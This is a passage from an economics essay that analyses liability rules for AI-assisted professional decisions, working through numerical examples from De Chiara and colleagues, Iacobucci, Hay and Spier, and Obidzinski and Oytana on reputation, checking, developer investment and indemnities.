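De Chiara and colleagues also argue, in Proposition 1(b), that developer liability can lead to too little risk-taking. They reason that a professional who isn't liable knows he won't bother to check the AI's output. If the AI is mediocre and he cares about his reputation, he therefore prefers not to use it. If he were liable, he would expect to check the output, and so would be willing to use the AI.

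At a given reliability and price, moving liability from the operator to the developer cannot make the operator less willing to act on the AI's output. He can ignore the AI, follow it unchecked, or check it and follow it if he finds no fault. Each option takes the same effort and carries the same expected reputational loss whoever is liable, but when the developer is liable, the operator saves any compensation he would have owed. So if using the AI with a check is worthwhile for him under operator liability, it is at least as good for him under developer liability. He may then skip the check, but only if that is better still for him.

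The proof leads to the same conclusion. It shows that the claim requires the detection rate m to be greater than

q(kd + HV) / (V[q(H + d) − V])

With V = 4, k = 0.2, q = 0.3, d = 14 and H = 20, which satisfy the proof's other conditions, this comes to about 1.002. But m is a probability, which the model assumes is below 1. In this example, a liable professional who could check perfectly would start using the AI at a reliability of 0.036, while one who isn't liable would start using it without checking at 0.034.

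Other values do not rescue the claim. The required detection rate is a weighted average of 1 and

kqd / [V(qd − V)]

The second number is the detection rate at which he would start to check under developer liability. The claim holds only if he doesn't check, so m must be below both that number and 1, and therefore can't exceed their average.

De Chiara and colleagues make the claim in their November 2025 working paper and repeat it in their March 2026 revision. Their finding that developer liability distorts checking doesn't depend on it. A liable developer might still reduce the use of AI by charging more for it, but then the higher price would cause the reduction, not the professional's expectation that he won't check.

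### Whether a lost reputation is a loss to society

Operator liability is efficient in the model only because society's loss from a bad outcome is also H + d. If d is a purely private loss, because business just moves from one surgeon to another, society loses H alone, and full liability makes the decision-maker too cautious. To give him a total stake of H, the law should set his share of the compensation at

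γ = 1 − d/H

If d is 4, he should pay 80 percent of the harm, and the developer can pay the remaining 20 percent so that the victim is still fully compensated. If d is 20, as large as the harm, his share should be zero. If d is 40, the formula gives a negative share, because he is too cautious even when he pays nothing.

The case against developer liability with d at 20 therefore depends on counting d as a social cost. If d is a purely private loss, the range from 0.101 to 0.833 is exactly right, and operator liability is the rule that distorts the operator's choices. Under that rule, he would ignore an AI with a reliability of 0.25 that was worth 0.44 per consultation to society. If half of d is a social cost and half is a transfer, the formula becomes 1 − d/(2H), and his share should be 0.5.

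A mistake about this matters less when the person has a smaller reputation at stake. Suppose d is 4 and entirely private, but the law still holds him fully liable. He behaves correctly at every AI reliability from 0.136 to 0.833, and outside that range society loses at most about 0.10 per consultation from his excess caution. If the law removes his liability instead, society loses 0.28 per consultation from his failure to check at a reliability of 0.5, and more with a worse AI. A court that doesn't know the size of d would therefore do less damage by ignoring a small reputational loss than by assuming a large one.

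The idea of deducting a firm's reputational loss from its legal penalty predates the debate about AI. Iacobucci (2014), in *On the Interaction between Legal and Reputational Sanctions*, attributes it to the legal scholars Cooter and Porat, and gives reasons why the firm's private loss may be a poor measure of the loss to society. If a good name only lets a firm charge more for the same sales, losing it moves money from the firm to its customers and leaves nobody else worse off. But if customers buy a high-quality service only when they know the firm can provide it, a good reputation makes a valuable sale possible, and information about which firms are careless creates value.

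In that second case, a penalty that deters everyone may not be ideal. If the law makes every architect check his AI's designs, clients can't tell which architects would also be careful about things that no law covers. Iacobucci argues that it may sometimes be better to set the penalty so that careful and careless firms behave differently, even if it deters less carelessness. This is hard to recommend for work such as bridge building, where a careless firm could endanger lives.

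### What it costs to punish through the market

The strongest opposition to product liability comes from Polinsky and Shavell, who started a debate about it in 2010. *Product Liability versus Reputation* (Ganuza, Gomez and Robles, 2013) summarises their argument that lawsuits are an expensive way to make firms careful, and that reputation and public regulation may provide much of the same incentive more efficiently. Ganuza and colleagues reply that reputation also causes losses, because customers punish a firm by refusing purchases that would have benefited both sides.

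In their model, a firm decides in each period whether to take care. Its customers can't observe that choice, only whether an accident happens. Carelessness always causes an accident, but care doesn't always prevent one, so customers sometimes boycott a firm that did nothing wrong. They have to, because if they forgave every accident that might have been bad luck, the firm would have no reason to take care. The best arrangement is the shortest boycott that still makes care worthwhile.

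A numerical example worked out from their formulas shows what this can cost. Suppose a firm charges 1.25 for a service that costs it 1 to provide with care and nothing to provide without care. Even when the firm takes care, an accident happens in 10 percent of periods and does 1.2 of harm. The firm values next period's income at 95 percent of today's. When there is liability, the court finds a careless firm liable half the time and never finds a careful firm liable.

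| | How long customers stay away after an accident | Share of periods in which a careful firm has no trade |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 11 periods | 52% |
| Reputation and liability | 3 periods | 23% |
| Reputation and liability, when customers can see the verdict | 4 periods, only if the court finds the firm liable | 0% |

Without liability, a careful firm trades for ten periods on average before an unlucky accident drives its customers away for eleven periods. Even a court that misses half the careless firms shortens the boycott to three periods, because the firm also risks having to pay damages. If customers can see the verdict, they can avoid boycotting firms that took care. The zero in the last row depends on the court never blaming a careful firm, and in practice some trade would be lost.

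Reputation and liability are substitutes here in that more of one reduces the need for the other. They are also complements, because liability makes reputation work where it would otherwise fail. With reputation alone, the firm in the example takes care only if it values next period's income at 89 percent or more of today's, and liability lowers that threshold to 76 percent. A surgeon close to retirement has few future patients to lose, so reputation alone may not be enough to make him check, but the threat of a lawsuit can provide part of the missing incentive.

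The model may overstate the drawbacks of relying on reputation, for two reasons. Its customers go without the service when they boycott the firm, whereas a patient who leaves one surgeon can usually find another. Ganuza and colleagues also leave out the cost of running the courts, which was one of Polinsky and Shavell's two objections. In a later model of online platforms that includes legal costs, Ganuza and others (2024) find that making the platform liable, in addition to the reputational punishment by consumers, generally raises welfare but may reduce it when those costs are large.

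Baker and Choi (2018), in *Reputation and Litigation*, treat legal and reputational punishment as costly and still find an advantage for the law. Raising damages brings more lawsuits, each of which uses up resources, but it also increases what the firm pays in lawsuits that victims would have brought anyway. If damages rise from 100 to 150 and the number of lawsuits from ten to eleven, the firm's bill rises by 650, of which 500 comes from the ten existing lawsuits. A tougher reputational punishment has no equivalent effect. Their argument is strongest when victims already sue often. That may not be true of harm from AI advice, since many victims will never learn that an AI was involved.

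### The law can change what a reputation is worth

The formula γ = 1 − d/H treats the reputational loss d as fixed, so a court could in principle measure and deduct it. Iacobucci mainly argues that this loss depends on the legal penalty, because people judge a wrongdoer by comparing him with those who behaved well, and the penalty changes who behaves well and who doesn't.

His argument can be applied to two kinds of law firm. Suppose checking AI output costs the first kind 7 and the second 12. A firm's future profits are 10 if clients know it is the first kind, 4 if they know it is the second, and 7 if they can't tell. Each firm compares its cost of checking with the expected legal penalty plus the loss of reputation.

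| Expected legal penalty for not checking | Who checks | Reputational loss from not checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither kind | At most 3 |
| 5 | Only the firms with low costs | 6 |
| 10 | Both kinds | At most 3 |

Without a penalty, no firm checks, so a firm that doesn't check looks like any other. A moderate penalty makes only the firms with low checking costs check, so clients can identify the others. A heavy penalty makes every firm check, and clients again can't tell which kind they have hired. So the reputational loss rises and then falls as the penalty increases. The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern is Iacobucci's. If costs vary continuously and most firms are near the average, he finds that the loss falls and then rises. A legislator who doesn't know how firms differ therefore can't predict even whether a higher penalty will increase or reduce the loss.

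This makes the deduction unreliable. Suppose a court observes a reputational loss of 4 under full liability and reduces the professional's share to 0.8. If his reputational loss then falls to 2, his total stake is 18 instead of the intended 20, and he stops checking once the AI's reliability reaches 0.767 instead of 0.833. If the loss instead rises to 6, he checks for too long.

Little direct evidence shows how large the effect is. Iacobucci discusses a study by Armour and others that found almost no connection between the size of a penalty and the reputational loss that followed it. He replies that his theory concerns the penalty firms expected before they acted, which depends on their chance of being caught as well as the fine. That is a fair reply, but it also means the study can't confirm his theory.

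### When a court finding creates the reputational loss

Clients often learn that a professional was careless only because a court established it, as with LoDuca in *Mata*. Patients can see that an operation failed, but not whether the surgeon checked the AI's advice. If only a court can discover such facts, reputation depends on the legal process it is supposed to replace. Shapira makes a similar argument in response to Polinsky and Shavell in *Law and Reputation*, saying that the strength of market forces depends partly on the existing legal system.

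Iacobucci shows that a clean record gives clients little information when courts catch few offenders. Suppose that half of all professionals are careful and clients can identify a careless one only after a court has penalised him. If courts catch 10 percent of the careless ones, a clean record raises the probability that a professional is careful from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If courts catch 90 percent, the probability rises to 91 percent. A low chance of detection with a very heavy fine may deter as well as a high chance with a light one, but it gives clients much less information.

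Developer liability could weaken this source of information. A victim who sues the developer has to argue about the AI, and both sides may have little reason to examine what the professional did with its output. A private settlement would reveal even less. Suppose a surgeon's reputational loss, d, is 20 under operator liability, and half of it comes from court findings about his own conduct. If developer liability eliminated those findings, d would fall to 10. That is below the example's V/q of about 13.3, so he would stop checking. Someone who measured his reputational loss while he was liable would have expected him to keep checking up to an AI reliability of 0.833.

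The loss of information would be smaller if someone else investigated. A professional body could hold hearings, or a hospital could review every failed operation and publish what it found. The surgeon's reputation would then no longer depend on who had to pay the victim.

Reputation also protects some victims better than others. Iacobucci reports that several empirical studies found significant reputational losses when a firm had wronged the people it traded with, but not when it had harmed outsiders or the general public. Customers avoid a firm that might cheat them, but they have less reason to avoid one that harms strangers. Reputation therefore protects a surgeon's patients and a lawyer's clients better than it protects the airline that had to expose the fake cases in *Mata*, or the people who cross a bridge that someone else commissioned. For outsiders like these, d is probably small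 even when H is very large, and the law has to provide most of the incentive to check.

### When the professional cannot pay

Liability can influence a professional only up to what he can pay. If his wealth is W, his stake in a bad outcome under operator liability is the smaller of H and W, plus d. With H at 20 and W at 15, he bears three quarters of the harm, like the decision-maker in the earlier example. With d at 4, he stops checking at a reliability of 0.806 instead of 0.894. If his wealth is below about 10.2, his stake is too small for him to check at any reliability.

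De Chiara and colleagues assume that both the professional and the developer can pay in full, and they accept that the best rule would change if either couldn't. They cite a 2005 model by Hay and Spier, in which a product's users harm other people. Making users solely liable works perfectly in that model as long as they can pay and everyone can observe how much the manufacturer invests in safety. If users can't pay, making the manufacturer cover the shortfall may be desirable.

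Covering the shortfall ensures the victim is paid, but it doesn't give the professional a reason to check. With d at 4 and a wealth of 5, he stands to lose 9 whether or not the developer pays the other 15, and he still acts on every favourable recommendation. Insurance can also weaken the reason to check for someone who could have paid. If his insurer pays the whole claim and his premium doesn't rise, he has only his reputation to lose.

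Reputation is a better substitute for missing wealth than for the law. A young surgeon with few savings may still have thirty years of income to lose. If her d is 20 and her wealth is 5, she checks the AI's output when its reliability is between 0.145 and 0.903, which is close to the range for a richer colleague with a d of 4 who can pay damages in full. But an anonymous freelancer who drafts contracts with an AI and can start again under another name has neither wealth nor reputation to lose, so someone else will have to check his work.

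## Who has a reason to make the AI more reliable?

A freelancer with no wealth or reputation to lose may never check an AI's output, but his clients would still be safer if the AI made fewer errors. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, the developer can pay to raise the AI's reliability from a baseline, p0, to a higher level, p. The general state of the technology provides the baseline for free. Users know p0 but can't see the developer's investment.

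### Why a developer that isn't liable invests nothing

Under operator liability, the developer's only income is the price, which depends on the reliability that users expect. Suppose the baseline reliability is 0.5 and users expect 0.7. The developer would get the same price whether or not it spent money to reach 0.7, so it keeps the money. Users foresee this, so they expect only 0.5 and pay accordingly. The developer can't convince them otherwise by charging a high price, because a developer with a poor product could charge the same.

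Developer liability gives the company a reason of its own to invest. If users don't check, harm occurs when the circumstances are bad and an unsound output happens to be favourable, which has a probability of q(1 − p)/2. The developer then pays H. It therefore improves the AI until the cost of a little more reliability equals the compensation this would save:

- marginal cost = qH/2 if users do not check
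- marginal cost = (1 − m)qH/2 if users check

Extra reliability saves the developer less when users check, because checks stop a share m of the harmful recommendations before the developer has to pay for them. In the running example (V = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3, m = 0.8 and k = 0.2), an extra 0.1 of reliability saves the developer 0.30 per consultation if users don't check and 0.06 if they do.

It makes sense to invest less in reliability when users catch most of the errors, but the developer's incentive falls much more than the value of reliability does. With a reputational loss of 4, that extra 0.1 of reliability is worth 0.44 to the user, the developer and the victims together if the user doesn't check, and 0.31 if he does. Checking reduces the value of reliability by 30 percent and the developer's incentive by 80 percent. This is because the developer loses nothing from an error that the user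 catches, while the user has still had to check and is left without usable advice.

Even when nobody checks, the developer in this example invests too little, because the extra 0.1 of reliability saves it only 0.30 but is worth 0.44 to everyone together. This shortfall depends on the numbers, although De Chiara and colleagues treat it as general. If bad circumstances are much more likely than good ones, a more reliable AI gives fewer favourable recommendations. A user who pays no compensation and has little reputation at stake then misses the chance to take profitable risks, and a developer that ignores the user's loss can invest too much. With q at 0.8 and d at 2, for example, the extra 0.1 saves the developer 0.80 but is worth only 0.76 to everyone together.

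### Checking against investment

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the conflict between checking and investment with the cost function

10[Δp(1 + p0)]² / 2

where Δp is the gain in reliability over the baseline. Each further gain costs more than the last, and the same gain costs more when the baseline is already high. With d at 4, users under developer liability never check, so the developer raises reliability by 0.3/(1 + p0)².

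The next table applies these formulas. Joint surplus is what the user and the developer earn together per consultation, after subtracting investment and full compensation for victims.

| Baseline (p0) | Operator liability: reliability and checking | Joint surplus | Chance of harm | Developer liability: reliability and checking | Joint surplus | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20, checked | 0.20 | 2.4% | No sale | 0 | 0 |
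| 0.5 | 0.50, checked | 1.12 | 1.5% | 0.63, unchecked | 0.99 | 5.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.80, checked | 2.04 | 0.6% | 0.89, unchecked | 2.19 | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 0.90, unchecked | 2.36 | 1.5% | 0.98, unchecked | 2.60 | 0.3% |

At a baseline reliability of 0.5, operator liability is better because the user's checks are worth more than the investment they replace. At 0.8, fewer errors are left to catch, so investment is worth more than the checks. The two rules are equally good at a baseline of about 0.65. At 0.9, users don't check under either rule, so operator liability only removes the reason to invest.

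At 0.2, a liable developer would have to pay out more than it could earn, so it would set a price nobody will pay. A developer that can choose its price would therefore never sell the coin-tossing AI that users would buy only to escape liability.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operator liability can be the better rule only where it makes users check. They also conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves, so a law that makes professionals liable for a mediocre AI may need to make developers liable for a good one. Mao, Huang and Shen (2026), in *Optimal Liability Design for Medical AI*, also find that the best level of liability changes with accuracy. As the AI improves, that level either falls steadily or first rises and then falls, depending on how uncertain the standard treatment is.

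The harm columns show how much the conclusion depends on full compensation. At a baseline of 0.8, developer liability produces the larger surplus but almost three times as much harm. That is acceptable if the payment of 20 fully compensates each victim. If the true loss is more than about 34 and courts still award 20, operator liability is better at this baseline too. A legislator should therefore switch to developer liability at a higher baseline for surgery than for contract disputes, where money comes closer to repairing the damage.

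For low-risk activities, which a professional would undertake even without advice, the conflict disappears. Under either rule, he acts on a favourable recommendation without checking it. If he acts against an unfavourable one, he pays for any harm himself. Liability therefore doesn't affect how he uses the AI's advice, but it still affects the developer's investment. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that developer liability is always better here, again assuming that the developer doesn't invest too much.

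The law can also split the compensation between the operator and the developer. If the operator pays 60 percent and the baseline is 0.5, he still checks, the developer invests a little, and joint surplus rises to 1.15, slightly more than under either pure rule. At a baseline of 0.8, the same split gives the operator too little reason to check and the developer too little reason to invest. Joint surplus is then 2.06, well below the 2.19 under full developer liability.

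The conflict arises because one payment has to motivate two parties. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* describes a similar problem in which the AI acts as the doctor and the patient may not follow the treatment. If medical records can distinguish the AI's errors from the patient's lapses and the natural course of the disease, strong liability for the AI's errors works well. If they can't, the payment that deters the AI's errors also insures the patient against his own carelessness.

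### When progress or reputation backfires

A higher baseline can reduce joint surplus under developer liability. Suppose d is 20, so users check if they expect reliability of 0.833 or less. With a baseline just under 0.815, the developer invests a little to raise reliability to 0.833. Users check, and joint surplus is 2.06. If the baseline rises slightly, users expect reliability above 0.833 and stop checking. The developer now has to pay for the errors users used to catch, so it raises reliability to 0.906, and joint surplus drops to 2.03.

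The developer would prefer to hold reliability at 0.833 so that users keep checking. It can't credibly commit to that level, because users know it would gain by secretly investing a little more. The loss in this example is small and disappears once the baseline reaches about 0.821. Developer liability remains better than operator liability throughout, although De Chiara and colleagues note that the drop could reverse that ranking with other values.

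Users' expectations can also be self-fulfilling. With the same d and a baseline of 0.78, users who expect a reliability of 0.80 check the outputs, and the developer then has reason to reach only 0.80, but if users expect 0.87, they don't check, and the developer has reason to reach 0.87. De Chiara and colleagues let the developer choose between these outcomes. If the developer can't influence what users expect, the same law and technology could lead to either outcome.

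A stronger concern for reputation can end investment altogether. The table shows this for developer liability and a baseline of 0.3.

| Reputational loss (d) | What the user does | Reliability | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Follows favourable advice unchecked | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| 20 | Checks favourable advice | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 40 | Does not use the AI | 0.30 | 0 |

As d rises from 4 to 20, the user starts to check and the developer cuts its investment. Once d passes about 34, the developer stops selling. At d = 40, for example, a worried surgeon would pay 0.29 per consultation for the AI, but the developer would expect to pay 0.40 in compensation. Raising reliability to 0.55 would solve this problem, because the AI would then be worth 0.26 per consultation after the cost of investment. But a surgeon who can't see the investment won't pay for it, so the developer doesn't invest.

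De Chiara and colleagues describe another way this can happen, when the user can't usefully check the AI's output. If d is 40, the user will follow the AI only if its reliability exceeds 0.588. He knows the developer would have reason to reach only 0.48, so he doesn't buy the AI.

### If users could see how reliable the AI is

These problems largely disappear if everyone can observe the AI's reliability. A fully liable user then pays more for a better AI because it reduces his own losses, and the developer receives the whole benefit through the price. De Chiara and colleagues show that operator liability then leads to both efficient investment and efficient checking. In the example with d = 4, joint surplus rises to 1.33 at a baseline of 0.5 and to 2.22 at 0.8, higher than under either rule when investment is hidden.

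*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) uses the same reasoning to reach its result for users who can pay for the harm they cause. A customer who bears all the harm wants the same level of safety as society does. The paper assumes a competitive market instead of a single seller.

A user who can't pay the full damages undervalues safety, even when he can see how safe the product is. An earlier version of the paper, Hay and Spier (2003), lists the consequences as too little care by users, too few safety features and too much use of the product. Take a user with a wealth of 5 and a d of 4, who stands to lose only 9 and doesn't check. An extra 0.1 of visible reliability is worth 0.215 to him but 0.44 to everyone together. If the developer must pay the 15 that he can't, the extra reliability also saves it 0.225. It can charge him 0.215 more, so it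 gains the full 0.44 and invests as much as it should for a user who doesn't check.

Hay and Spier call this *residual-manufacturer liability* and find it best when users are alike. When users differ, it can distort how much of the product people buy, because those willing to pay more may also be more or less likely to cause harm.

Independent testing could make reliability at least partly visible. A lawyer would have to audit hundreds of drafts to measure a low error rate, but a testing body could do so once for everyone. Even an imperfect test can help. Suppose the price rises by only half as much as it would if users could see every improvement. At a baseline of 0.5, the developer then makes half the efficient investment. Because the first improvements are the cheapest, this achieves three quarters of the possible gain, and joint surplus under operator liability is 1.28. However, the developer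 may improve only what the test measures. A medical benchmark covering only common diseases would give it no reason to reduce errors on rare ones.

### Would competition help?

De Chiara and colleagues leave open what several competing developers would do. Competition lowers prices, but competition alone doesn't let a developer charge more for an improvement that users can't see. Under operator liability, developers would still have no reason to invest in reliability unless users learned from experience which AI was better and switched to it.

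Under developer liability, competition could reduce investment in reliability. An improvement to an AI model benefits all its users, so the amount the developer saves in compensation grows with the number of users, while the cost of the improvement stays largely the same. If two developers split what was one developer's market, each saves half as much from the same improvement. With the cost function above and a baseline of 0.5, each would raise reliability by 0.067 instead of 0.133, and both would pay for similar work. This result comes from applying the model to a larger market, and it leaves out the pressure to offer a visibly better product.

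### Voluntary indemnities

A developer can also accept liability by contract through an *indemnity*, a promise to cover a customer's legal costs or damages. In September 2023, Microsoft announced that it would protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI software had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can encourage people to use the product and commit the company to invest more in avoiding infringement. Microsoft's promise concerned copyright, so it would not help a surgeon who operated because of a fabricated study.

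The model can be used to work out when a developer would offer a broader indemnity. Suppose the law makes operators liable, d is 4, and the developer considers promising to pay all the compensation when a user follows its AI's advice.

| Baseline (p0) | Price without indemnity | Price with indemnity | Expected compensation | Investment | Profit with indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 2.29 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
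| 0.8 | 2.04 | 2.65 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 2.19 |

Without an indemnity, the developer invests nothing and pays no compensation, so its profit equals the price. It would therefore offer the indemnity at a baseline of 0.8 but not at 0.5. The developer is a monopolist and captures the whole joint surplus, so it prefers the arrangement that makes that surplus larger. It would therefore start offering indemnities at the baseline where developer liability becomes the better rule.

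This suggests that a legislator who can't judge how good the technology is could make operators liable and leave developers free to take over that liability. Making developers liable and letting them pass the liability to operators is harder. De Chiara and colleagues point out that product liability law often forbids contracts that limit a producer's responsibility, as the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive does. Such a ban wouldn't prevent a developer from indemnifying an operator, because an indemnity increases the developer's responsibility.

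The argument depends on users understanding what the indemnity is worth. Someone who believes the AI almost never errs will pay little for protection against its errors, so the developer has less reason to offer it. The developer's decision may also depend on how users differ. *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability* (Hua and Spier, 2019) studies a firm whose customers have accidents at different rates, and finds that the firm accepts liability by contract when the customers who have more accidents gain less from the product, after subtracting the harm they expect. This condition may not hold for AI, since a surgeon who takes on dangerous cases may have many bad outcomes and also gain the most from good advice.

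Many developers warn that their models make mistakes and tell users to verify the output, rather than offering an indemnity. De Chiara and colleagues note that such a warning may relieve developers of some legal responsibility. It may encourage checking, but if courts accept it as a defence, it also weakens the developer's reason to invest in reliability.

### When users misjudge the AI or themselves

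In two models, the economists Marie Obidzinski and Yves Oytana drop the assumption that users judge correctly. In both, a single manufacturer chooses the quality of its AI, but the problem is that some users misunderstand what they are buying. Hidden investment is not a problem in these models, because the price responds to quality.

Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, consider systems such as self-driving cars, which act alone most of the time but sometimes need a human to take over. The manufacturer chooses how autonomous the system is. More autonomy means fewer interventions, but also a less attentive user when one is needed. *Sophisticated* users know that their attention will lapse, while *naive* users don't take the resulting harm into account. In the main version of the model, users choose only whether to buy the system, not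 how attentive to be.

Their numerical example assumes that every intervention costs the user 40 in effort.

| | No AI | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the user must intervene | Always | 60% | 20% |
| Expected harm per intervention | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Development cost per user | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Total expected cost per user | 50 | 41 | 39 |

It would be best if everyone used the highly autonomous system. Three quarters of the users are sophisticated. If users are liable for the harm, the manufacturer can sell the low-autonomy system to everyone for 14 and earn 9 per user, compared with 7 from the highly autonomous system. (The paper gives a profit of 11 for the low-autonomy system, but that requires a price of 16, which sophisticated users would refuse.) The manufacturer therefore chooses too little autonomy, because naive users won't pay to avoid harm they don't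 foresee.

If the manufacturer is liable and sells to everyone, it chooses the better system because it earns 1 on that system and loses 1 on the other. But it can earn more by raising the price until only sophisticated users buy. They will pay more because the system now relieves them of liability. Obidzinski and Oytana calculate that the manufacturer would earn 2 this way with high autonomy. They don't consider doing the same with low autonomy, which by their method would earn it 5.5. The manufacturer would therefore sell the less autonomous system at a price that excludes a quarter of users, and the total cost would be 44.5 per user, compared with 41 under user liability.

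In the general model, making the manufacturer fully liable leads to the right level of autonomy as long as it sells to everyone. But the more liability the manufacturer bears, the less profitable selling to naive users becomes, and it may not develop the system at all. The best split of liability depends on which problem is larger. But if users can choose how attentive to be and all of them know their limits, they should bear the whole liability. They then have the right incentive to pay attention, and the price already gives the manufacturer the right incentive to invest.

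*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies AI that only gives advice. The AI predicts whether the circumstances are good, and the user decides how much effort to put into finding out whether the risky action would be worthwhile even in good circumstances. For example, an AI might predict that a patient has cancer, while the doctor works out whether intensive treatment would benefit him. The user's effort can prevent harm by revealing that there is nothing to gain from taking the risk, but it doesn't check the AI's prediction.

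If users judge the AI's accuracy correctly, full operator liability leads to the right effort and the right accuracy. Users who overestimate its accuracy make too little effort. They also pay for the improvement they perceive, which affects how much the manufacturer invests. Suppose the AI's accuracy rises from 80 to 90 percent. If users think it has risen from 90 to 95 percent, they pay for only half the improvement, and the manufacturer invests too little. If they think it has risen from 82 to 96 percent, they overpay, and the manufacturer invests too much.

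Giving the manufacturer part of the liability can help when users overpay for improvements. The manufacturer then chooses a lower accuracy, closer to the right level, and users respond by making more effort. But users also have less at stake, which reduces their effort, so the benefit isn't certain. The effect is even less predictable when users underpay. A liable manufacturer pays less compensation if it makes the AI more accurate, but it also knows that users will then make less effort and that it will pay for part of the resulting harm.

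Obidzinski and Oytana don't say which mistake is more common, but users seem more likely to underpay for improvements when an AI is already very accurate. Nobody can believe that an AI is more than 100 percent accurate, so the gap between belief and truth must close as the AI approaches perfection, and users must on average perceive less improvement than there is. Over-trust is therefore more likely to reduce investment as AI gets better, and sharing liability has the least certain effect when over-trust reduces investment.

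A legal minimum for accuracy could replace some of this reliance on prices. The manufacturer would be liable if its AI fell below the minimum, and the user would be liable otherwise. Obidzinski and Oytana doubt that courts could set the minimum well or cheaply measure how much a company had invested, especially with deep learning systems that even their creators find hard to interpret. A minimum also can't stop a manufacturer from investing too much.

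Competition could correct some of these mistakes. A monopolist has no reason to tell users that they overrate its AI, but a rival might. But in the 2024 model, Obidzinski and Oytana expect competing manufacturers to offer separate products, and the one for naive users would still have too little autonomy, while the one for sophisticated users would have the right level.

### When the developer makes the AI too autonomous

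The manufacturer in the 2024 model errs towards too little autonomy, partly because the model assumes that more autonomy reduces expected harm. Chen and Hua, in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, find that a product can also have too much autonomy. They study partly autonomous products, again with self-driving vehicles as the example. These products can cause ordinary accidents and, rarely, harm too large for any company to be held liable for all of it. A developer that won't have to pay the full cost of a catastrophe has too little reason to avoid designs that could cause one.

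Chen and Hua's remedy is to make the developer pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents. This can reduce excessive autonomy and increase welfare even if it also reduces spending on research. If research reduces the AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule can lead to both the right level of autonomy and the right amount of research. If research aims specifically at the extreme risk, liability alone can't achieve both. In the version published in The Economic Journal, they conclude that regulations limiting the extreme risk can work better in that case.

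## Does a better checker always make AI more beneficial?

If an AI's reliability stays the same, better checking makes it more useful. The user catches more unsound outputs or spends less effort catching them, and nobody is worse off. In the model by De Chiara and colleagues, a higher detection rate (m) or a lower cost of checking (k) also widens the checking range. The table below applies their formulas to the running example under operator liability (V = 4, d = 4, H = 20, q = 0.3 and k = 0.2). The two right-hand columns are for an AI with a reliability of 0.5.

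| Detection rate (m) | The user checks when p is between | Value of the AI per consultation | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.342 and 0.611 | 0.64 | 6.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.253 and 0.833 | 0.88 | 3.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.136 and 0.894 | 1.12 | 1.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.063 and 0.910 | 1.24 | 0.4% |

Someone who can't check at all would get 0.60 per consultation from this AI, so a poor checker gains little from checking. Better checking is also worth less when the AI is more reliable, because there are fewer faults to find. Raising the detection rate by 0.1 adds 0.08 per consultation at a reliability of 0.5, but only 0.03 at 0.8.

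The user may not keep this gain. De Chiara and colleagues find that more efficient checking leads to higher prices. The developer in their model is a monopolist facing identical users, so it captures the whole gain. In a market with many different users, if only one lawyer became better at checking, she would keep the benefit, because the developer would have no reason to change its price for her alone.

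### When the developer responds

Better checking can make an AI less reliable, because a liable developer invests less in reliability when users check. De Chiara and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3 that a higher detection rate can reduce reliability by more than is efficient.

The paper gives no figures for this result, so this example applies its formulas to a professional with a lot of reputation at stake: V = 4, d = 20, H = 5, q = 0.3, k = 0.5 and baseline reliability p0 = 0.5. The developer is liable, and raising reliability by Δp costs it [Δp(1 + p0)]².

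With a detection rate of 0.4, the user checks only if reliability is between 0.258 and 0.300. Baseline reliability is already higher, so he never checks, and the developer raises reliability to 0.667. The joint surplus is 1.22 per consultation. With a detection rate of 0.8, the user checks if reliability is between 0.155 and 0.611. If he checks, the developer raises reliability only to 0.533, which is within that range, so checking is worthwhile for him. The joint surplus is then 1.02, which is 16 percent lower even though the detection rate has doubled.

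The AI is still safer with checking. The chance of harm falls from 5 to 1.4 percent, which saves 0.90 per consultation because each case of harm costs 25 in compensation and lost reputation. But the user takes the risky action in 42 percent of consultations instead of 63 percent, so he forgoes gains of 0.85, and he also spends 0.30 on checks. The developer saves only 0.06 on investment. These losses outweigh the savings, but checking would give the better outcome if victims actually lost more than about 10.5 per case while courts still awarded 5.

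Introducing checking would raise the chance of harm only if the developer reacted much more strongly. With this cost function and a detection rate of 0.8, the developer would have to remove more than 83 percent of the baseline's unsound outputs when nobody checks, compared with a third in the example.

### Two expectations that can both come true

The better checker lowers joint surplus only if users also come to expect the less reliable AI. Even with a detection rate of 0.8, users who expect a reliability of 0.667 don't check, because that is above the limit of 0.611. The developer then has reason to reach 0.667, just as it did when the detection rate was 0.4. The expectation of a more reliable AI can therefore be self-fulfilling, and so can the expectation of a less reliable one.

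De Chiara and colleagues choose between the outcomes based on which one the developer prefers. The developer's costs, which are expected compensation plus investment, are 0.31 without checking and 0.07 with it, so by this measure the developer chooses the outcome with checking. The researchers argue that the user's payment does not affect the comparison.

The paper does not include the following objection or its calculations. The user would pay 1.53 for an AI he expects to be reliable enough to use unchecked, but only 1.10 for a worse one that he has to check. After costs, the developer earns 1.22 without checking and 1.02 with it. A developer that could influence the user's expectations would therefore choose the outcome without checking, and the better checker would do no damage.

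Comparing costs alone can never favour that outcome. At any given level of reliability, checks reduce the compensation the developer expects to pay and leave the cost of investment unchanged, so the developer's lowest possible cost is always lower when users check. The comparison therefore never reverses, contrary to De Chiara and colleagues' description of a developer that switches to lower reliability once m is high enough. A developer that has already sold the AI also can't bring about checking by secretly reducing its reliability, because the user decides whether to check based on what he expects, and a hidden change doesn't affect that.

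Their general conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. The upper limit of the checking range rises with the detection rate m, and in the example it exceeds 0.667 when m exceeds 0.95. Users who expect a reliability of 0.667 then want to check, so the outcome without checking can no longer persist.

| Detection rate (m) | Possible outcome under developer liability | Reliability | Joint surplus | Joint surplus under operator liability |
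|---|---|---|---|---|
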